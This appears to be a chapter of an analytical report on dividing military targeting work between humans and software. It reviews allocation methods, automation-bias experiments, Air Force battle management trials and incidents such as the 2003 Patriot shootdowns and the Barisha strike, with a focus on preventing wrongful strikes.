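The team won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. Both robots fell 12 times, so better walking doesn't explain the difference. But the teams differed in many other ways, and the method's inventors were also its users, so the score is weak evidence that the method caused the win. The story of the script is stronger evidence because it compares versions of one system within one team.

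It transfers only partly to targeting. The team could see that its script was bad when the robot failed to pick up the hose, and could try again the same afternoon. After a strike, the grain warehouse would look exactly like a destroyed depot from above, so a targeting staff could repeat that error for months without any sign that the design needed revising.

### Fourteen rules for judging a display

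Interdependence analysis suits systems that have not been built yet. A force that already has software may want a quicker way to judge it, and *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for doing so. Michael Rayo later asked colleagues to retire the phrase "functional allocation".

The rules fall into five groups: noticing events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting between perspectives, and coordinating. The researchers drew up a first version from 120 articles and revised it after eight practitioners tried it on five designs. Thirteen others then used the revised version to rate two technologies each, on a scale from 1 (the design clearly violates the rule) to 5 (the design clearly applies the rule), and the researchers revised the rules again based on their comments.

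Four of the rules bear directly on the warehouse:

- **Data in context.** A display should show current data alongside past data and related facts. A resting heart rate that sets off a hospital alarm may be normal for a marathon runner. Likewise, "ammunition depot" means less beside a review date from nine years ago.
- **Defer to people.** Users must be able to take full control, and the software's output should not sway their judgment unduly. An "approve" button beside a confidence score of 94 percent meets the first half of this rule at best.
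- **Modulating involvement.** People need enough time to step in, as well as the ability. An officer with forty other proposals on the same shift may not have it.
- **Conveying misalignment.** A display has to show where the software's picture of the world is wrong, even when the software cannot detect this itself.

The last rule is impossible to follow literally, because software cannot report an error it has not detected. Jalaeian and colleagues offer a workable version, which is to show the output next to information the software did not use. For example, a recent photograph of the street door beside the words "ammunition depot" would let the officer see the conflict.

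Another of their rules is that software should interrupt people as little as it can, given the danger of misleading them. They rank designs from silent display, through highlighting, recommending and interrupting, to a hard stop and finally a takeover. The screen could show the old review date in small type, turn it red, make the officer acknowledge it, or block approval until an analyst has looked at the site. The rule doesn't settle which of these to use. Small type is easy to miss, but an officer who has to acknowledge 12 warnings in a shift may start clicking them away.

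The rules take much less work to use than a full table, but they mostly concern what a user sees. None of them directly requires a route for the analyst's doubt to reach the database, although the need for one was among the main results of the interdependence table. Jalaeian and colleagues also say that others still need to test whether the rules lead to better designs.

### Starting from the work

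Interdependence analysis begins with a list of tasks and a known team, while cognitive work analysis begins earlier, with what the work has to achieve and what limits it. Jens Rasmussen, Kim Vicente and others developed cognitive work analysis in the 1990s, and Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, propose it for teams that include AI. They think most models of people and automation cover the work itself too briefly, and that a scheme for one person and one machine cannot describe a network of many people and machines.

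The analysis has five parts, and the designer names no people or machines until the fourth. For targeting, it might go like this:

1. **The work domain.** The designer writes down what the system is for and what constrains it. The force wants to cut the enemy's supply of ammunition, must spare civilians, and works in a world where a building can change its use without changing its roof.
2. **The activity.** It follows that somebody or something has to establish the building's current use before a strike.
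3. **The strategies.** There are several ways to do that, such as comparing images over months, finding a street photograph, reading the land registry, or calling someone who knows the port.
4. **The organization.** The designer asks who *could* carry out each strategy, and rules out only those who can't or may not. An analyst could read the registry, and so could software with access to it.
5. **The competencies.** Whoever reads the registry has to know the language and be able to tell a lease from a sale.

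With this approach, the need to know the warehouse's current use comes out of the description of the work, so the designer relies less on having thought of the right task in advance. It also leaves room to reassign work as machines improve, because the list of strategies stays much the same and only the list of who or what could carry them out grows.

Naikar and colleagues want the division of work to emerge during the work itself, with people and machines taking on each other's roles as events require. Their main example is an imagined ambulance service. Software plots the fastest route, a dispatcher overhears that a road is blocked and suggests a detour, and the driver sees a way across a golf course. The software then plans a new route from there, so no one party chose the final route. They also cite a study of military transport planning in which the software's proposed schedules were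 usually obsolete, partly because the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the software's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of options than they might have found alone.

Targeting staffs could use some of this freedom when they look for evidence, but they need much less of it for approval. In one of the field studies behind the approach, most of the firefighters reported breaking standard procedures to serve the larger goal. A targeting officer who skips validation for the same reason may be doing what the procedure exists to prevent. Cognitive work analysis can handle this by treating the authority to approve as a fixed constraint, but the designer has to include that constraint.

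Designers have used parts of the approach for automation requirements and for teams on maritime surveillance aircraft, but Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had used it to design a self-organizing team of people and AI when they wrote. They also note that the joint cognitive systems literature has many accounts of work in control rooms and hospitals but doesn't clearly explain how to get from those accounts to a design.

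### Combining allocation with interdependence

Roth, Sushereba and Militello made the main attempt to join the two traditions in 2019. They reviewed methods of function allocation for highly autonomous technology and found that most projects had used only one. They recommend that designers combine four activities: analyzing what the work demands, exploring different ways to distribute it, examining how the parties would depend on each other in normal and abnormal conditions, and weighing the options against one another. Baber and colleagues treat the last activity as the core of the proposal, which they summarize as the view that allocation is fundamentally a search through trade-offs.

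For the warehouse, a designer might compare three options, using the earlier assumptions of 41 proposals, 12 old entries and 20 minutes per site:

| Option | Analyst time | Errors it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Software identifies every site and the officer approves | None | Whatever the officer happens to notice |
| Software identifies every site, and analysts review those with old entries | 4 hours | Outdated entries, including the warehouse |
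| Analysts identify every site | Almost 14 hours | Outdated entries, and also recent ones that are wrong |

The middle option looks attractive, and neither tradition would have reached it easily alone. Ability ratings suggest that software should do the matching, and the interdependence table shows when the software needs help. But the option also has to work in abnormal conditions. If jamming cuts off the analysts, the software must either hold the 12 proposals or release them without review, and somebody has to decide which in advance.

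The method also leaves the final choice to the commander, because whether catching an outdated entry is worth four hours again depends on *w*, the commander's weighting of wrong strikes against missed targets.

In the application closest to targeting, Ernst, Militello and Roth expanded the approach to six activities, including simulation, and applied it to the US Army's planned Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft. They examined how large a crew the aircraft needed and which functions to automate during an attack mission. They argue that traditional allocation has often used machines' strengths while neglecting people's, and has underestimated the work of supervising automation. Their case covers a crew in flight, but the warehouse error was in a folder long before any crew took off.

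In *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016) describe their work on a DARPA program for air battles in which pilots and battle managers direct groups of drones. They treat observability and directability as requirements for the interface, which has to support coordination that includes allocating targets among pilots. They also warn of a "double-bind", in which a person is responsible for the team's errors but the automation has the authority to act. The paper presents a concept and a plan for testing it, so it shows that designers of military software can use these terms, but not yet that the resulting interfaces work better.

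### The cost of the analysis

Interdependence tables grow quickly as parties are added. Each way of sharing a task needs one column per party, so if every party takes a turn as performer, a team of *p* parties needs *p*² columns. The robot and its operator needed four. A chain of software, analyst, lawyer, officer and pilot would need 25. If a designer splits the ten targeting functions into five tasks each, with three capacities per task, the table has 150 rows. That makes 600 ratings for two parties and 3,750 for five. At a minute per rating, the five-party table would take more than 62 hours to fill in, and a new version of the software can make part of it obsolete.

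Many of those cells are trivial, since the lawyer, for example, would never be asked to fly. A force could also start with the rows where an error would pass unnoticed into an approved strike. For the warehouse, those are the match, the date and the signs of civilian use. Cognitive work analysis has no obvious shortcut like this, and Naikar and colleagues call the scale of the effort a sticking point.

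The ratings are also coarse and subjective. Yellow covers both a detector that errs once in a thousand images and one that errs once in three. Since almost nothing in targeting is fully reliable, an honest designer would color much of the table yellow, and would then need error rates to decide which rows matter. Two designers may also disagree about whether an analyst "can" find out who rents a building, especially if one is thinking of a quiet week and the other of the first day of a war.

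Simulation may help map these dependencies. A *computational methodology for the allocation of work* (2019) uses models of the tasks and the environment to find dependencies and quantify the teamwork and communication each allocation requires. Its case study is a team of people and robots in space. A simulation of a targeting staff would show how many messages pass between the analyst and the officer, but it would include an outdated folder only if the modeler had thought to add one.

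The largest gap is validation in targeting. The robot contest tested the design of one operator's controls, and the rules for displays rest on practitioners' comments. Voshell and colleagues propose a better test for battle management, in which evaluators add complications to an exercise and check whether a simpler display has made people and software worse at tracking the real situation. For the warehouse, evaluators could plant outdated folders among the real ones and compare how many get through with and without the review date on the officer's screen.

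## Measuring how well people and machines do together

A force that plants outdated folders in an exercise tests the officer and the software as a pair. It is cheaper to have one team score the detection model and another score the reviewers, then multiply the two error rates. But the product can be a badly wrong estimate of the pair's error rate, as the invented rates in the earlier comparison show.

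### Two checks on the same record

In that comparison, a machine and a person each judged 900 military and 100 civilian sites. Suppose the force now has the machine nominate sites and a person review each nomination. The machine missed 45 military sites and wrongly judged 10 civilian ones to be military, so it nominates 865.

The reviewer wrongly passes 8 percent of civilian sites. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's, 8 percent of the 10 civilian sites get through, or 0.8 of a site. The force also misses more targets, because the reviewer rejects 15 percent of the military nominations. Only about 727 of the 900 military sites remain after both checks.

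The calculation multiplies two shares:

share of civilian sites approved = (share the machine passes) × (share of those that the reviewer also passes)

If the errors are independent, the reviewer misses the usual 8 percent of the machine's errors. But the machine often errs because something about the site is misleading, and the same thing may mislead the reviewer. Suppose 6 of the machine's 10 errors come from outdated records, like the one on the grain warehouse, and the reviewer relies on those records too. All 6 get through. The reviewer catches 92 percent of the other 4, so about 6.3 civilian sites get through in total. If haste also cuts the reviewer's catch rate on those 4 to 50 percent, 8 get through.

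| Arrangement | Civilian sites approved | Share of the machine's 10 errors that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | No reviewer |
| Reviewer with independent errors | 0.8 | 92% |
| Reviewer who relies on the same 6 stale records | 6.3 | 37% |
| The same reviewer in a hurry | 8 | 20% |

Reviewers can easily end up rushed. Reviewing 865 sites at 20 minutes each takes 288 hours. Six reviewers working eight hours each have 48 hours in total, or 3.3 minutes per site. Spending 20 minutes on every site would take 36 reviewers.

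In this example, about 5.5 extra civilian sites get through because of the shared records, and fewer than two because of haste. Thirty more reviewers would therefore help little if they only reread the same records.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

The hypothetical reviewer approves the stale records because they have no information that contradicts them. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, test whether people also follow a machine when they have contrary information.

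One of these experiments concerned a Tomahawk missile, then being planned by the US Navy, that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike could involve up to 128 missiles. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the controller's screen should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Their subjects were 64 engineering students, who had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. Each student solved two problems on paper by circling a missile in a table of missiles, targets and times. In one problem, symbols ranked the candidate missiles from poor to best fit. Half of the students had intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

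The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and whether the ranking was right made no difference to their speed. Accuracy with and without the ranking did not differ significantly. But when Cummings and Guerlain separated good rankings from bad ones, they found significantly more wrong answers among students who had received a bad one. The effect could be smaller than it looks, because the statistical test is meant for paired answers. Each student saw only one ranking, so the comparison seems to be between two separate groups of 32.

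They then divided the function so that, in the next prototype, software would find every missile that could reach the target and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. A Fitts list could have suggested the same division, since searching 128 missiles suits a computer, but they dropped the recommendation because of what they saw when people used it.

Cummings and Guerlain also cite a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than pilots without it when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong.

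Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University found the same pattern in hospital work (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which patients in ten historical cases were heading for an emergency. Participants worked with several combinations of AI predictions and explanations. Under every combination, they did better than without AI on the cases where the algorithm was most correct, and worse on the cases where it was most misleading. The researchers propose that evaluations of such systems should, at a minimum, measure people and AI together and include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly.

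The second requirement matters because an average can hide the damage. Suppose officers working alone judge 80 percent of sites correctly. With the software they judge 90 percent correctly when its advice is right and 40 percent when its advice is wrong. If the advice is right nine times in ten, the average is

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 percent.

The software passes a test of average accuracy even though it halves the officers' performance on the sites where they are the last safeguard. On these figures, it raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than 80 percent of the time.

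Time pressure may increase people's use of the advice. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues), people planned missile strikes with the help of software. They used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. More use is harmless if the software is right, so this result is worrying only in combination with the others.

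### Who follows bad advice

If some people resist bad advice better than others, a force could choose or train its reviewers accordingly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for such differences among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. A supposed teammate then usually offered an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was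 right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. People with a moderate background did so 25 percent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, with people who know a little about AI trusting it most.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half of the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to take advice from a supposedly well-tested source. In the practice rounds they did barely better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 where guessing would give 2.5.

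In the follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

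The cadets were less easily misled. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to the AI's answer 8.3 percent of the time when it was wrong, against 18.2 percent for the civilians. These switches made up 3.9 and 9.0 percent of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct during practice against 52 percent for the civilians, but the estimate adjusts for that and for sex, age and background in AI.

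The gap may come from military training, the kind of person who goes to West Point, or timing. The civilians took the survey in 2022, most of them before they could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues favor training but say they can't prove it.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as "extensively" tested as when it was described as still in testing, and whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. The sources with the better description were right no more often than the others, so this result is less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest when they interpret it as well-placed trust. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which is a good habit only if such claims are true.

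Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was far more common than excessive trust. This conclusion is doubtful because the number of trials behind the figure almost equals the number of all easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. If the figure were taken literally, people would have rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The count probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

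### Beating the better of the two

A reviewer who catches some of the machine's errors doesn't necessarily improve the result, because reviewers also reject good nominations. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, use a stricter standard called complementarity. A pair has it only if

result of the pair > the better of (person alone, machine alone).

Whether the invented reviewer meets this standard depends on how heavily the commander weighs a wrongly approved civilian site. For a commander who counts one as 10 missed military sites, the machine alone costs 145 and the machine with a fully independent reviewer costs 181, so even the ideal reviewer makes things worse. A commander who counts it as 100 gets a different answer:

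| Arrangement | Cost if one civilian site counts as 100 missed military sites |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1,045 |
| Person alone | 935 |
| Pair with independent errors | 253 |
| Pair that shares 6 stale records | 805 |
| The same pair in a hurry | 973 |

The first two pairs each do better than either of their members alone. The hurried pair does slightly worse than a person working alone at the normal pace, even though it has two checks instead of one.

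Experiments up to 2023 mostly failed to find complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 of these experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while content creation tasks tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to show gains when people alone did better than AI alone, and losses when AI alone did better.

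The models in those experiments are now several generations old, so the average is weak evidence about current software. The last finding may apply better to current software, because someone who is worse than the machine and can't tell when it is wrong will overrule it in the wrong places. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example from US aircraft carriers. Pilots of the F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they do, and correcting it makes a crash more likely. They remain responsible for the aircraft and are instructed in the manual to watch the launch closely.

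This finding supports part of what a Fitts list does. A designer who knows how well the person and the machine each do alone can reasonably guess whether a reviewer will help. The finding also implies that, as machines get better at identifying targets, a growing number of reviewers will make the result worse unless they have information that the machine lacks.

Chen and colleagues object that earlier work judged complementarity one decision at a time, although people adjust their trust as they go. A programmer may accept an AI assistant's suggestions quickly, become careful after a few bad ones, and relax again when it seems reliable. A targeting officer who has approved 200 correct proposals in a row reviews differently than at the start of the week, so a short test may measure only the careful phase. The argument comes from a position paper, is based partly on a workshop with 70 participants,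 and still needs testing in a targeting cell.

### A direct test of a Fitts-style division

Designers have used Fitts lists for decades, but few experiments have compared an allocation that follows the list with one that reverses it. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with a robot arm. The task imitated polishing damage off a metal surface, which requires putting the tool in the right place and pressing with the right force. According to a Fitts list, people are better at finding the place and machines at applying a steady force.

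Twenty-six people did the task in four ways, while a screen under the tool showed how much damage was left. Pressing where there was no damage created new damage, which was used to measure error.

| Who places the tool | Who presses | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 | 0 |
| Person | Robot | 113 | 21 |
| Robot | Person | 109 | 12,368 |
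| Robot | Robot, with a person supervising | 91 | 5,269 |

The division that follows the Fitts list did much better than the reverse. People caused significantly less new damage with it, found it less frustrating and felt more in control. Mol and colleagues conclude that the list still applies to this kind of work, and it clearly does for choosing between the two mixed divisions.

However, neither mixed division was faster or caused less damage than people working alone. The better one reduced physical effort, which is a good reason to use a robot in a factory. Comparing only the two mixed divisions would have shown whether the person or the robot should press, but not whether the robot improved the work.

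The supervised robot was the fastest. The researchers had programmed it to stray off the damaged area at fixed points, and the supervisor had to press a button to stop it. Supervisors usually did, but the typical supervised run still left more new damage than the typical run by hand. That difference was not statistically significant, and the runs by hand varied widely.

Experiments like this are still rare. In *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, Begum and Aqlan (2025) found 149 relevant papers from 2000 to 2024 and analyzed 17 in detail. They conclude that future research should find out how the make-up of a human-machine team leads to its results under a particular division of functions.

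### The Air Force's battle management trials

The US Air Force runs the trials closest to targeting. Since 2025, in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, companies and military programmers have built software for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight. AFCEA, a military communications association, says the series is meant to find out how much AI can speed up and improve decisions.

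*Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025), published that June, describes the first trial, which focused on recognizing things in the battle that a crew could act on. The second, held in Las Vegas that summer, focused on choosing a weapon for a known target. The main public account of it is the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Seven teams first watched crews work without software, then built tools for them in two weeks. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews without them, with about the same accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

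That is about 300 solutions per problem. A commander who gave each one ten seconds would need 50 minutes to review them, so the software also has to select which ones to show, and how it ranks them matters more than how many there are. The U.S. Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, a rate at which 90 of every 300 would be invalid. It says that a single adjustment would have raised the rate to over 90 percent.

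The third trial, in September 2025, used harder problems. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber with the refueling, cyber and air defense support it needs. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people working by hand took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. The organizers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output).

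This is strong evidence that software should draft such plans, and it is the kind of evidence needed to compare abilities. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because it compares the best of several tools (97 percent) with people in general (48 percent). Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, so the crews were working outside their routine. The organizers also added the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it.

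The figures do not measure how well the crews did with the software. A crew picking at random from the best tool's plans would have chosen a viable one 97 percent of the time. A crew adds something only if it can recognize the other 3 percent or tell which viable plans are better. One American participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the output was about an "80%" solution and a good starting point. That suggests the crews improved the plans, but measuring the finished plans would give better evidence. Nguyen also said that this experience increased trust in the software, which is an improvement only if the crews can still spot a bad plan.

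The series continued in July 2026 with a two-week trial, described in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Air Force and Space Force operators tested tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment called MASH. A later trial could measure complementarity with little extra work by scoring crews alone, software alone, and crews with the software on the same problems.

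### From the laboratory to the targeting cell

The experiments support both traditions, but on different questions. The robot study and the third DASH trial show that comparing abilities can show whether a person or a machine should do a task, but the studies of wrong advice show that the comparison can't predict how well a person will supervise the result. Nobody could have predicted from the Tomahawk students' unaided scores, or from the algorithm's scores, how many students would follow a bad ranking.

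How well the results apply to targeting depends partly on who took part. The cadets did better than civilians of their age, so results from students probably exaggerate how often trained officers would follow advice they can check. But training doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

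The tasks matter more than the people. In the aircraft experiments, the evidence against bad advice was on the screen, next to a guide to the three features. The researchers excluded the harder rounds from their measure of bias because one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice. The grain warehouse resembles those harder rounds because everything on the officer's screen agrees with the wrong label. Even an officer who never follows advice against visible evidence would approve the strike. The laboratory rates of 8 or 18 percent therefore don't show how often officers would miss an error of this kind.

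Bad advice is also much rarer in the invented review, where 10 of 865 nominations are wrong, or about 1 in 87. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. People reviewing the output of an accurate targeting system might therefore be less careful than the participants in any of these experiments.

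The nursing study is closer to targeting in one way, because its cases came from real records and some were misleading. But a targeting officer rarely gets the prompt feedback that nurses and the people guiding the robot had. A nurse who misjudges a patient usually finds out within hours, and the people guiding the robot could see new damage appear under the tool.

It is also unclear how rushed real reviewers are. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that operators of the Israeli system Lavender had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a laboratory limit of 7 seconds gives reviewers less time than they have on the job, and the choice of confidence cutoff deserves as much testing as reviewers' speed.

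### What an acceptance test should measure

Before a force accepts a targeting system, it could run the three-way comparison on sites whose use is already known from independent evidence. One group of reviewers would work without the software, the software would work alone, and a second group would review the software's proposals as on an ordinary shift.

Evaluators should focus mostly on cases where the machine is wrong. These are rare, so evaluators have to plant them. If 10 in 865 nominations were wrong, it would take 8,650 nominations to see 100 errors. Evaluators could instead give 20 reviewers 100 proposals each, 5 of them wrong. If the reviewers approved 63 of the 100 wrong proposals, the true approval rate would probably lie between 54 and 72 percent, which is precise enough to show that the review is failing. Planted errors would be about four times as common as real ones, so the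 reviewers might be more alert than they would be in a war.

The test can detect shared errors if it includes two kinds of planted error. Half should come from a record that both the software and the reviewer use, such as an old folder, and half should be visible to a person, such as a tractor labeled as a missile launcher. The invented reviewer with 20 minutes per site would approve all 50 errors of the first kind but only 4 of the 50 visible ones. Reporting only the overall catch rate of 46 percent would hide this difference, and so hide the need for a second source of information rather than a more careful reviewer.

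Evaluators should also record the time per decision and run the test at the pace the force expects in a war. Woods's law of stretched systems predicts that commanders will turn saved time into more targets, so a test at a comfortable pace would soon be out of date. Reviewing 100 proposals takes about five and a half hours at 3.3 minutes each and more than 33 hours at 20 minutes each. Testing both paces, and one or two in between, would show the pace at which reviewers begin to miss errors they would catch with more time. The force could then use that result to set the maximum number of proposals per shift.

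Evaluators need a separate exercise to test recovery, because errors will get through any review. After an officer has approved a strike, they could give an analyst the lease on the warehouse and time how long the order to turn back takes to reach the pilot. In another run, they could switch off the software mid-shift and measure how long the staff take to identify sites correctly by hand.

The evaluators should put the same warehouse back into the exercise a week later. If the software proposes it as a target again, that shows the staff stopped the strike but did not correct the folder.

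## What went wrong at Barisha, Minab and the Patriot batteries

In an exercise, evaluators know which records are wrong because they planted them. After a real strike on the wrong target, investigators usually have one failure to study, incomplete records and witnesses with reasons to protect themselves. The quality of the evidence varies widely between cases. Official inquiries documented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation of that year's strike on Minab.

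### The Patriot crews of 2003

Patriot is an American air defense system. Its software tracks and classifies whatever the radar picks up, and the crew can set it to fire by itself or to wait for an order. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars, and both airmen aboard died. In April it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

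The British defense ministry's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a limited picture of the air traffic around them. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

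In the F/A-18 case, Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters told its crews to make their launchers ready but did not order them to fire. The system was set to fire automatically, so it launched.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' role for the Army after the war and summarized his findings in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argues that designers automated one control function after another without asking what job this left for the crew, who went from controlling the system to watching it. The Army then trained them in fixed drills, although recognizing a rare misclassification takes more expertise than routine operation. Hawley recommended raising the standard of training and redesigning the crew's role so that people could actually supervise engagements.

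Wrong classifications were rare, but so were enemy missiles. By Hawley's count, US batteries fired on 11 targets, nine of them real missiles. The Defense Science Board, in a 2005 report on Patriot, put the number of coalition sorties at about 41,000. The two shootdowns therefore amount to

2 ÷ 41,000 = about 1 sortie in 20,000, but 2 ÷ 11 = 18 percent of engagements.

A crew could see the software handle thousands of friendly aircraft correctly and still have good reason to doubt it when it reported a missile.

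A comparison of human and machine abilities justifies much of the automation, because nobody can intercept a ballistic missile by hand. The same comparison counts against the rest of the design, which gives people the job of monitoring, something Fitts's group already expected them to do badly. The obvious fix is to let the software fire by itself only during a missile attack and have a person confirm isolated tracks. That might have saved the F/A-18, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because a person did make the decision to fire on it.

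The joint approach focuses on information the crew could have had that the software lacked. It would have given the crew a link to the wider air picture, practice with false alarms and permission to wait. It also better explains the loss of the F/A-18, since the order to make the launchers ready was harmless in one mode but fatal in the other. Hawley's recommendations fit this approach well and resemble Bainbridge's ironies of automation. But if the track had been a real missile homing in on the radar, a crew that waited could have died.

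### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, at Barisha in northwestern Syria. Some 300 meters away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. US helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released its results.

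Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026) retells her account in *Maven's dawn* for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. A named survivor describes the attack, but the link to Maven depends on Manson's reporting. Shabibi does not say how the software labeled the vehicle or what else anyone checked before the helicopters fired.

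By a comparison of abilities, detection was rightly assigned to the software, which worked. The mistake was in identification, which a Fitts list from 2019 would have left to people. Either someone did it badly or nobody did it during the raid. The remedy would be to make identification a separate step, assign it to a particular person and forbid firing on detection alone.

In the joint view, the detection also changed the commander's job. The vehicle would probably have driven past unnoticed without Maven, but once Maven detected it, somebody had to judge it quickly while most of the sensors that might have shown where it came from were pointed elsewhere. Better detection creates more identification work, so a designer would connect the two tasks. When the system detects a vehicle, it could also turn a second sensor to it, retrieve any earlier footage and show how long anyone had been tracking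 it.

This remedy is the more useful of the two, because assigning identification to a person doesn't help if that person lacks the information to do it. But if the commander had good footage and misread it, a second sensor might not have helped. Switching the detector off would also have been risky, since an unnoticed vehicle could have brought fighters to the raid.

### Somalia before and after Maven

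One attack can't show whether Maven made such mistakes more common. Shabibi therefore turned to Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars has figures for the two years on either side:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

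Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. A few unusually deadly strikes could produce a difference of that size.

The US government had also loosened its rules in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This let commanders strike with less approval from Washington and without near-certainty that no civilian would be harmed, which could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The change came nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules.

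The figures therefore don't show that Maven killed more civilians. Shabibi makes the more careful claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, which is a fair answer to people who say it did. But the change of rules could also hide a real benefit. The Pentagon could make a much more informative comparison between strikes with and without Maven, but it keeps the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms classified.

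### What is established about Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

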